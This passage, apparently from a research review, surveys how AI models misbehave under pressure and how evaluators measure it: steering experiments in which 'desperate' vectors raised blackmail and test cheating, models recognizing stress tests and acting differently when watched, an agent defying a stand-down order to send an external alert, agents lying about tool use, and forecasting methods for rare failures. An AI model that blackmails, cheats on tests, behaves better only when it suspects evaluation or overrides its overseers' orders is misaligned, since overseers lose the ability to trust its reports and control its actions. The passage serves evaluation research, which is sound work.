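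*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt at a programming task with an impossible time limit. It peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests. The vector also became active under scarcity, when the model noticed during a long coding session that it was using up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

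To find out whether the pattern affects behavior, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model is running:

*steered activations = original activations + strength × emotion vector*

In a set of blackmail scenarios, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone 22% of the time without steering. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in the programming tasks. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

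Other vectors had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to reveal the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Steering toward "desperate" sometimes made the model cheat while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so an evaluator looking for signs of distress in the text could miss the change.

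The steering experiments are causal evidence that these patterns influence behavior, but they don't establish that ordinary pressure works through them. To test this, researchers could put the model under pressure while holding the "desperate" vector at its usual level in calm conditions, and see whether the extra misbehavior disappeared. Adding the "calm" vector is a weaker test because it could counteract the pressure through some other mechanism.

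*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors could be tracking situations, such as an agent running out of options, rather than emotions. People use emotional language to describe such situations, so a vector built from emotional stories would pick them up. On this view, the "desperate" signal falls after a successful cheat because the agent is no longer stuck.

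Peiris supports this with results from the system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Steering the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and steering it toward negative ones made them less common. That is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that negative emotions cause misbehavior, though different emotions could lead to different kinds of misbehavior. Peiris proposes measuring the emotion vectors in episodes Anthropic had analyzed with other tools, in which the model hid what it was doing. If the vectors did not change during those episodes, something other than emotion would have to explain the behavior.

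*World Properties without World Models* (2026) also casts doubt on what the story method proves. It used a much simpler technique that represents each word by the same set of numbers in every context. Averaging these numbers was enough to identify a story's emotion, out of twelve options, 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Being able to read an emotion from a model's activations is therefore weak evidence that the model represents more than vocabulary. This objection doesn't affect the steering results. Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, objects that human emotions reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, and that Claude's vectors change its output without doing this.

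For predicting behavior under stress, which failures the vectors precede matters more than whether they count as emotions. Anthropic suggests monitoring them as an early warning. If Peiris is right, a monitor for desperation might catch a stuck agent that was about to cheat but miss a confident one that was about to delete files. It's unknown whether these patterns explain why pressure has large effects in some tests and small ones in others. Finding out would require measuring them in both kinds of test and in more than one developer's models.

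### What did safety training cover?

A model may misbehave under pressure because its safety training contained nothing like the situation it is in. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues think this is the main reason Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). Nearly all of those models' safety training consisted of chats without tools. They suggest that when a model was put in the role of an email agent facing replacement, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted like the AI characters it had learned about from fiction.

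Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this account. A new name may have weakened the link to the character that safety training had shaped. But the model still misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different kinds of examples. They measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of data are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

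| Added training data | Amount | Average misbehavior rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with an acceptable response | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with a response that also explains the ethical reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior in nearly identical situations helped surprisingly little unless they included reasons. Although the model had no tools and was under no threat itself in the advice conversations, they worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas. Much of their effect came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

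Training in calm conversations can change what a model does under threat. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced blackmail, from 65% to 19%. Few of these texts resembled the test scenarios, so the improvement is more likely to carry over to untested situations.

Training on the test scenarios is riskier. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on them. A low score on a well-known stress test may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model for that test.

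These experiments are good evidence that training data affects behavior under pressure. They are weaker evidence about what caused the original blackmail, because added training can stop a behavior even if the lack of that training didn't cause it. Kutasov and colleagues came closest to testing the gap itself when they added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to existing safety exercises. The model never needed the tools, but its scores on the three tests improved slightly faster.

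Claude Sonnet 4's results in PropensityBench fit this explanation less well. Its safety training had the same gap, yet it had the second-lowest score under pressure of the twelve models, in tasks that depended entirely on tools. A gap in training evidently doesn't lead to failure in every unfamiliar setting. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating, and cheating is one of the most common ways that agents fail under pressure.

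### Two models with the same calm score

In PropensityBench, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had nearly identical scores in calm conditions, but their scores differed by about 66 percentage points under pressure. When the tool had a harmless name instead of an alarming one, their scores under pressure were 47.1% and 78.6%, a gap of about 32 points. Roughly half of the original gap therefore depended on the alarming name.

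The cause of the other half is unknown. Both models faced the same broken tool and the same messages, so the scenario can explain the gap only if they reacted to it differently, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did when Zhong and colleagues offered them an exit. Differences in training are a plausible cause, but Google's training differs from Anthropic's in many ways, and an outside evaluator can't change one difference at a time.

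An outside evaluator can run the same tasks in eight versions of a scenario, covering every combination of an exit or no exit, alarming or harmless names, and urgent or neutral messages. The results would show how much each feature contributes and whether some matter only in combination. Testing a single version can mislead, even when it includes pressure. In tests by Hopman and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro had a scheming rate of 7% with the Comet passage but no file-editing tool, and adding that tool raised the rate to 59%.

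## Do models behave differently because they recognize a stress test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, the result may poorly predict its behavior in real use. This problem affects any safety evaluation but could be worse for stress tests. To put a model under heavy pressure quickly, an evaluator often has to combine several unlikely events. For example, the company may decide to replace the model on the same afternoon that an email reveals an executive's affair. A harsher scenario may therefore be easier to recognize as a test.

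### Three ways to measure recognition

The simplest measure is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use, which shows whether the model can recognize a test when asked. A second measure, stated awareness, is how often a model writes in its reasoning, without being prompted, that it may be in a test. The third is how often the model engages in what researchers call metagaming, or reasoning about how people will grade or oversee its work.

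Williams and colleagues applied all three to GPT-5.2. In the table, "alignment tests" are two groups of evaluations, one for scheming and one for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

| Measure | Tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 98.9% to 100% of all traditional evaluations | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests | 0.018% |
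| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 61.9% to 76.0% of alignment tests | 0.12% |

GPT-5.2 recognized math problems and routine coding tasks as tests just as reliably as dramatic scenarios, so the first row doesn't show that dramatic tests are easier to spot. The model mostly relied on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests came largely from people informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

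The other two rows show a very large gap between alignment tests and real use. But the real conversations are a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, and few of them are likely to involve a crisis, so the 0.018% is weak evidence of how often GPT-5.2 would suspect a test in a real emergency.

Newer models are better at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. A model's score is how often it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, so chance is 50%. Scores ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

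These scores also depend on how researchers measure recognition. Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could leave another scoring near chance. Every model they checked also rated transcripts written by Claude as more like real use, so the choice of real conversations can change the ranking. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures across 37 open models and found that most of the measures didn't correlate with each other. So anyone who claims that one model is "more aware" than another needs to specify the measure.

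### Cues from the environment and cues from the task

Souly and colleagues distinguish two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect a test. Environment cues come from poor simulation, such as a tool that returns an obviously fake result or a user who doesn't write like a real one. Task cues come from what the model has to do. If a model is rarely asked to retrain its own successor, such a request is good reason to suspect a test, even if every file looks genuine.

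To separate the two, they summarized tasks from records of real work that AISI staff had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran them again in their simulated environment. They then gave models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which was more likely to be a test. Because the tasks were of the same kind, only the environment could reveal which transcript was simulated. Most models did worse than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time.

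When the simulated transcripts came from the sabotage scenarios instead, the same models recognized them reliably, often because the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high. Models also mentioned a possible test more often in safety-related research tasks than in general ones, and a threat of replacement generally made the Opus 4.5 preview more suspicious. These results are better evidence than OpenAI's figures that the content of a stress test can reveal that it is a test, although the experiments didn't increase the severity step by step.

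An evaluator can reduce environment cues with better simulation, but removing task cues may also remove the stress. Task cues aren't always a problem, though. Souly and colleagues point out that if the same tasks occur in real use, the model will be suspicious there too, so the test still represents that use. An agent that behaves well under a simulated threat because it suspects a test might also behave well under a real threat for the same reason. But that good behavior would disappear once such threats became routine and the model stopped suspecting a test.

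### Recognition doesn't always change behavior

A model may recognize a test without behaving differently. Across all of AISI's scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for the Opus 4.5 preview. But models often mentioned this possibility, did the task anyway, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

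*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) looked for a more deliberate response, in which a model recognizes that a prompt tests its preferences and then chooses against what the grader supposedly wants. This stayed rare across successive models in the line behind OpenAI's o3, even as reasoning about grading became more common. It was much more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the relevant text was in the user's message.

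To find out whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior, researchers have to vary that recognition and keep the task the same. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with 17 models and 313 forbidden requests, each wrapped in a role-play jailbreak. They began each model's reasoning with a fixed passage stating that it was being evaluated. The average safety rate, the share of responses without harmful content, rose by 33%. QwQ-32B's rate rose from 9% to 98%.

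This is strong evidence that the thought of being tested can make a model refuse more often. But a definite statement at the start of the reasoning may influence the model much more than a passing suspicion. When suspicion arose without this intervention, it often didn't change the answer. For example, DeepSeek-R1 still gave unsafe answers in 94.4% of the cases where its reasoning leaned toward refusing. The experiment also used jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how recognizing a test affects an agent with a deadline and a broken tool.

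Fan and colleagues also found that models were 2.55 times as likely to recognize an evaluation when they could see records of their five most recent test interactions. Their safety scores were 28.2% higher with these records than without them. An evaluator who runs an agent through a series of stress scenarios should therefore clear the agent's memory between them.

Other researchers have changed models' internal activations instead of their written reasoning. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from stated awareness of being tested, and in some cases the model became more likely to take tempting opportunities to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an earlier steering study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the size and direction of the effect varied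 between models. So evaluators can't correct for awareness by adjusting every model's score by the same amount.

### The bias can go either way

A model may behave better in a test because it expects somebody to check its work, or worse because it thinks the scenario is fiction and nobody can get hurt. In either case, the measured misbehavior rate is an average of the rates when the model suspects a test and when it doesn't, weighted by how often each happens.

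Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 90% of stressed runs. If it misbehaves in 2% of those runs and 30% of the others, the measured rate is 4.8%, far below the 30% expected in a real crisis that it took seriously. If the two rates are reversed, the measured rate is 27.2%, but the model would misbehave only 2% of the time when it believed the situation was real. A high recognition rate therefore makes a result harder to interpret, but it doesn't indicate whether the result is too high or too low.

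The effect also distorts comparisons between calm and stressed tests. If a model identifies a dramatic scenario as a likely test and behaves more carefully as a result, the comparison will understate the harm that pressure does. If it plays along with the story instead, the comparison will overstate that harm.

The evidence is much stronger for the first kind of bias. Besides the experiments already described, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work by Aranguri and Bloom, who found that stated awareness often goes along with safer behavior. The idea that models misbehave because a simulation has no consequences is still mostly a hypothesis. Li and colleagues raise it as a possibility, and it fits the suggestion by Kutasov and colleagues that Claude 4 models treated blackmail scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story. But a model can continue a story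 without concluding that it is in a test, so that suggestion doesn't settle whether recognizing a test leads to misbehavior.

### What happens when audits become more realistic?

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make automated audits harder to recognize. They used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, in which an auditor model simulates the user and the tools. Their main technique has four steps:

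1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool result.
2. A second copy of the model under test criticizes the draft and explains how to make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more real.

In the main version, the auditor wrote four drafts at each turn, put each through two rounds of criticism, and used the best one. The measure of success was the realism win rate, or how often the tested model judged an audit more realistic than a genuine transcript. A rate of 50% would mean the model couldn't tell them apart. The table shows the results for up to 149 scenarios, along with the change in a judge's overall score for concerning behavior.

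| Model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, revised audit | Misbehavior score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The audits became more convincing, but all four models still picked out the real transcript most of the time, and Opus 4.8 did so in 93% of comparisons. The models may have been relying partly on the type of task, because the audits concerned unusual situations and the real transcripts were ordinary chats and coding sessions.

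Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated everyday coding tasks from the first message of a real session and compared each result with the original. Even with the best single technique, win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%. In AISI's similar comparison, the best model was right only 62% of the time, equivalent to a win rate of 38%. The two studies used different simulations and prompts, but the contrast suggests that an environment that fooled models from 2025 may not fool newer ones.

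The change in misbehavior scores may not be an effect of awareness, because the revisions also changed the scenarios. Harmful requests became less blatant and built up more gradually, the audits ran longer, and there was less pressure to act. If awareness does explain the change, three models had been hiding some misbehavior, and GPT-5.5 had been playing along with what it took to be fiction.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it found evidence of false reports to the regulator, and a director ordered it to stand down. When it learned that another false report was due in an hour, it defied the order and sent an external alert. In the revised audit, no false report was imminent, nobody ordered it to stand down, and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the rest to management. It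 may have behaved better because it was under less pressure.

Sonnet 4.6 moved in the other direction, partly because it was more willing to help when harmful tasks looked like routine work. It refused at once when a prompt openly described a darknet drug market. When the revised prompt read like ordinary shopping software, it searched for sellers and ranked them before it recognized what it was doing. The revision hid the harm as well as the test, so this doesn't show that Sonnet 4.6 had previously behaved well because it recognized a test.

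The loss of pressure is a serious drawback for stress testing. Ahlqvist and colleagues note that realism usually conflicts with following the intended audit, and the revised versions followed their original instructions less closely. An evaluator who optimizes only for realism may end up with a convincing test that measures behavior only in calm conditions.

### Awareness that a model doesn't state

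In an earlier version of the same experiment, the revisions reduced the judge's average score for stated awareness in Opus 4.7 from 19% of the maximum to under 1%. Yet the model could still recognize tests when asked, judging the real transcript more realistic 89% of the time.

How often a model suspects a test while it works probably lies between these two measures. Ahlqvist and colleagues treat stated awareness as a lower bound and recognition on request as closer to an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the two are so far apart that we can learn very little from them about how often suspicion affects its behavior. Outside evaluators may not even have the lower bound. Souly and colleagues recorded no stated awareness for GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

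Looking for signs of suspicion can also make it harder to detect. In AISI's tests, the evaluator model could rewind a conversation after the tested model voiced suspicion and try a different approach. The new approach may make the scenario more convincing, or the tested model may still be suspicious but not say so. Souly and colleagues expect the second outcome to be a minor problem with current models, because the evaluator doesn't search very hard.

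Researchers can look for unstated awareness in a model's activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe, a simple mathematical test for a particular distinction in the activations. They derived it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an evaluator. In all six open models they studied, the probe could distinguish benchmark questions from real users' prompts better than chance. But a judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the probe's score barely predicted which responses contained such signs (the correlation was always below 0.19).

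The probe may be detecting topic and style, which differed between the benchmark questions and the real prompts. A model can represent the difference between an exam question and a chat without drawing any conclusion about its situation. Heidari and colleagues also measured whether the signal affected what models said about being in a test, but not whether it made the models behave more safely.

A more direct experiment would run calm and stressed versions of the same task, suppress the awareness signal in both, and check whether the gap in misbehavior changed. This requires access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models usually don't have. Steering can also damage a model's output. At some settings, Heidari and colleagues got empty responses from one of their models, and a judge that counts only harmful actions would rate an agent that produces nothing as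 perfectly safe.

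## Can records of ordinary use forecast misbehavior, including rare failures?

Evaluators who worry that a model will recognize an invented test can use real conversations instead. OpenAI replays them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. This works fairly well for common failures in ordinary use. Very rare failures may not appear even in a million replayed conversations, so researchers have looked for ways to extrapolate from less extreme cases.

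### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call OpenAI's method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each one up to a particular user message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
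4. A grader model with fixed instructions checks the replies for each kind of misbehavior. The share that it flags is the forecast, which the developer then freezes.
5. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, which covered four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Of the 20 behaviors they tracked, eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they froze their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, though they had improved the method after the model's release.

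### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across the three forecast models. The median error was a factor of 1.5, equivalent, for example, to forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 when the actual number was 10.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because reusing the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, would have done almost as well. An independent calculation from the published rates gives a correlation of about 0.88 for the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts and about 0.87 for the reused rates. Both are high because GPT-5.4's actual rates varied widely, from 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies, and behaviors that were common in one model tended to be common in the next.

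Williams and colleagues planned a formal version of this comparison in advance. They scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures. Deployment simulation scored better than assuming no change for 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

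| Behavior | Previous model | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and the old rate alone could not have predicted the threefold increase. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change from the old rate would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

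To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages and the model were the same as in real use, so any difference in the rates had to come from the replay itself. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This suggests that better engineering could improve the forecasts considerably, although the estimate comes from a single release.

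Deployment simulation was more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, which a forecast of no change can't do. Williams and colleagues compared it on harmful content with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which are real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7 of 13. For smaller changes, deployment simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9 of 14, which is little better than chance.

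A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change a lot, so the overall score of 20 out of 27 is a better guide than the 12 out of 13 to how much to trust a single prediction.

### Hard cases are a poor guide to ordinary use

The results for the difficult prompts bear on whether behavior in hard cases predicts behavior in ordinary ones, the reverse of the usual question. For example, GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the difficult prompts about non-violent crime and GPT-5.4 failed none, but the rate in real use fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues also used the difficult prompts to forecast rates in real use, by fitting a line for each behavior to the results of three earlier models. For non-violent crime, the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, about a sixteenth of the actual rate.

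One reason is that OpenAI chose prompts that an earlier model had failed. A new model can do better on them only because its weaknesses are different, and it can also develop weaknesses that the prompts don't cover. If every model passes, the prompts can't distinguish between them. No model failed any difficult prompt about extremism, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6.

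However, the gap between 12 and 7 correct predictions is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were these ties on extremism. Without them, the scores are 9 of 10 for deployment simulation and 7 of 10 for the difficult prompts. The remaining difference comes entirely from one behavior, help with violent crime.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved safely less often in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but results improved substantially when it was told the test's actual purpose and worsened substantially when it was told a false one. Some of the failures in these tests may therefore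 come from agents misunderstanding what the evaluator wants, so a bad test result can overstate the risk in real use.

If hard cases don't predict ordinary behavior well, ordinary behavior probably doesn't predict hard cases well either, because a correlation is the same in both directions. But OpenAI's difficult prompts are chat requests with no deadline or broken tool, so they are only indirect evidence about operational pressure.

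### A ranking that did carry over

Other evidence suggests that records of ordinary use can forecast misbehavior. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed 10,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that audits models in invented scenarios, many of them high-stakes. For these eleven, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. By comparison, the calm and pressured rankings in PropensityBench had a correlation of 0.64.

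WildChat conversations are among the calmest test conditions. About two thirds of the sample had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Surprisingly, testing with them still produced almost the same ranking of models as Petri did.

Sheahan and Carroll suggest two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is right. A broad tendency toward safe behavior may show up in both ordinary and high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as making things up or being too compliant, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about behavior when the stakes are high.

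The models' ages may also explain some of the agreement. Both sets of scores improved over time, and if newer models are better at everything, almost any two safety tests will rank old and new models in a similar order. Comparing models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test. It would also help to compare WildChat results with individual behaviors in Petri, such as resisting oversight, instead of with one overall score.

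### What the records leave out

A forecast from deployment simulation applies to the mix of conversations in the sample. If 1% of conversations involved some kind of stress, the GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000 would contain about 7,000 of them, enough to estimate a separate rate for stressed use. Williams and colleagues don't report one, so readers can't adjust the overall forecast for a month with more stress than usual.

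Williams and colleagues also excluded from their sample many of the settings where operational pressure is most likely, including business accounts, coding agents, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, and conversations with attached files. A replay also can't show how the new model would respond to a manager who keeps asking, because the new model writes only one reply and the earlier replies come from the old model.

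Replays can preserve some stress, though. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the results of the agent's tool calls. It could see the original session, so it could reproduce failures that had occurred there, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. Williams and colleagues wanted to keep these failures because unexpected ones often lead to misbehavior. When the simulator had the original session, a copy of the code and other information, its sessions were so realistic that a model trying to pick out the real one did no better than chance. But such a replay includes only the failures that happened while the old model was working, so it won't include an outage worse than any in the records.

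Attacks are harder to replay because old conversations contain only the attacks people tried on the old model, and attackers will adapt to the new one.

WildChat illustrates how quickly forecasts get worse when conditions change. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, before most chatbots had many tools, but they still predicted ordinary failures in OpenAI's recent models reasonably well. Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviors most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest.

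Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show that the method would work after a sudden change in what models can do. They add that new tools and world events could also make a forecast fail. OpenAI has since encountered such a change in capabilities. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that existing pre-release evaluations had missed. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed deployment simulation as a method to use alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

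### How much can a clean record rule out?

Even if conditions stay the same, a sample may be too small to contain a rare failure. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each use, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* uses is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

An evaluator who has seen no failures can ask how large *p* could be before such a clean record became implausible. The usual cutoff is a 5% chance:

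*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = −3.0. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p ≈ 3 / n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in *n* trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, the evaluator would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The table shows the failure rates that remain plausible after failure-free records of different lengths.

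| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 100 |

If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a test of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. An evaluator would need thirty million for a 95% chance. But a service that handles a billion conversations would produce about a hundred such failures, which matters a lot if each one is a catastrophe.

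These bounds also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Finding a kind of failure that nobody is looking for takes more data. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, 700,000 conversations were enough to detect new misbehavior that occurred at least once in about 35,000 replies. The rule of three alone would have given a bound of one in 233,000.

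The most doubtful assumption is that conversations are independent of each other. The same assumption was the most doubtful one for borrowers, because they share one economy. If a major outage happens once every two years, a million conversations from one uneventful month may contain no information about it.

### Forecasting the worst query

The only information the rule of three uses about each test is that the model passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) also uses how likely each query was to fail. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the elicitation probability. Among a thousand queries that all passed, some may have had a one-in-a-million chance of failing and others a one-in-a-hundred chance. The pattern among the riskiest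 of these can help predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

Jones and colleagues first convert each query's elicitation probability *p* to a score, using natural logarithms:

*score = −log(−log p)*

The score rises with *p*. They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above *s* falls along a straight line:

*log(share of queries with a score above s) = a × s + b*

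The slope *a* is negative, since fewer queries have higher scores. Jones and colleagues estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test. Among *n* queries, the worst one should be roughly at the level that only a share of 1/*n* exceeds. Setting the share to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives:

*forecast worst score among n queries = −(log n + b) / a*

Reversing the first formula turns this score back into a probability:

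*p = exp(−exp(−score))*

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use for problems such as estimating the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect a Gumbel distribution here, but they are still assuming it, and they check the assumption against data.

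Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 0.1% chance. Continuing the line gives:

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

A test of a thousand queries with one answer each would very probably find no harmful answers. But a user who happened on the worst query in a million would need only about 20 tries to get one.

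To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecasts against the actual worst query. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). When they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest, the average error was a factor of about 250.

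The errors behind the 50-fold average varied widely. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. Many of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, because Jones and colleagues mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test that counted any answer containing the key information, and there the average error was only about 1.5-fold. In the main experiment, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

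Another of their experiments involved no attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for ordinary jobs, such as sales or medical assistance, and gave the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need the forecast. The experiment also measured questionnaire answers rather than an agent's actions.

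All these results depend on the test queries and the later queries coming from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues changed the number of queries but not the kind. This seriously limits what the results can tell us about stress, because the line describes the kind of query that produced the ten highest scores. If 1% of use is stressful, a random sample of 1,000 queries will include about ten stressed ones, and these may well be the ten that determine the line. If only one use in 100,000 is stressful, the sample will almost certainly contain none. The line will then describe the riskiest calm queries, and extending it to a million queries won't account for the ten or so stressed ones among them, however badly the model handles those.

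### Making rare answers common

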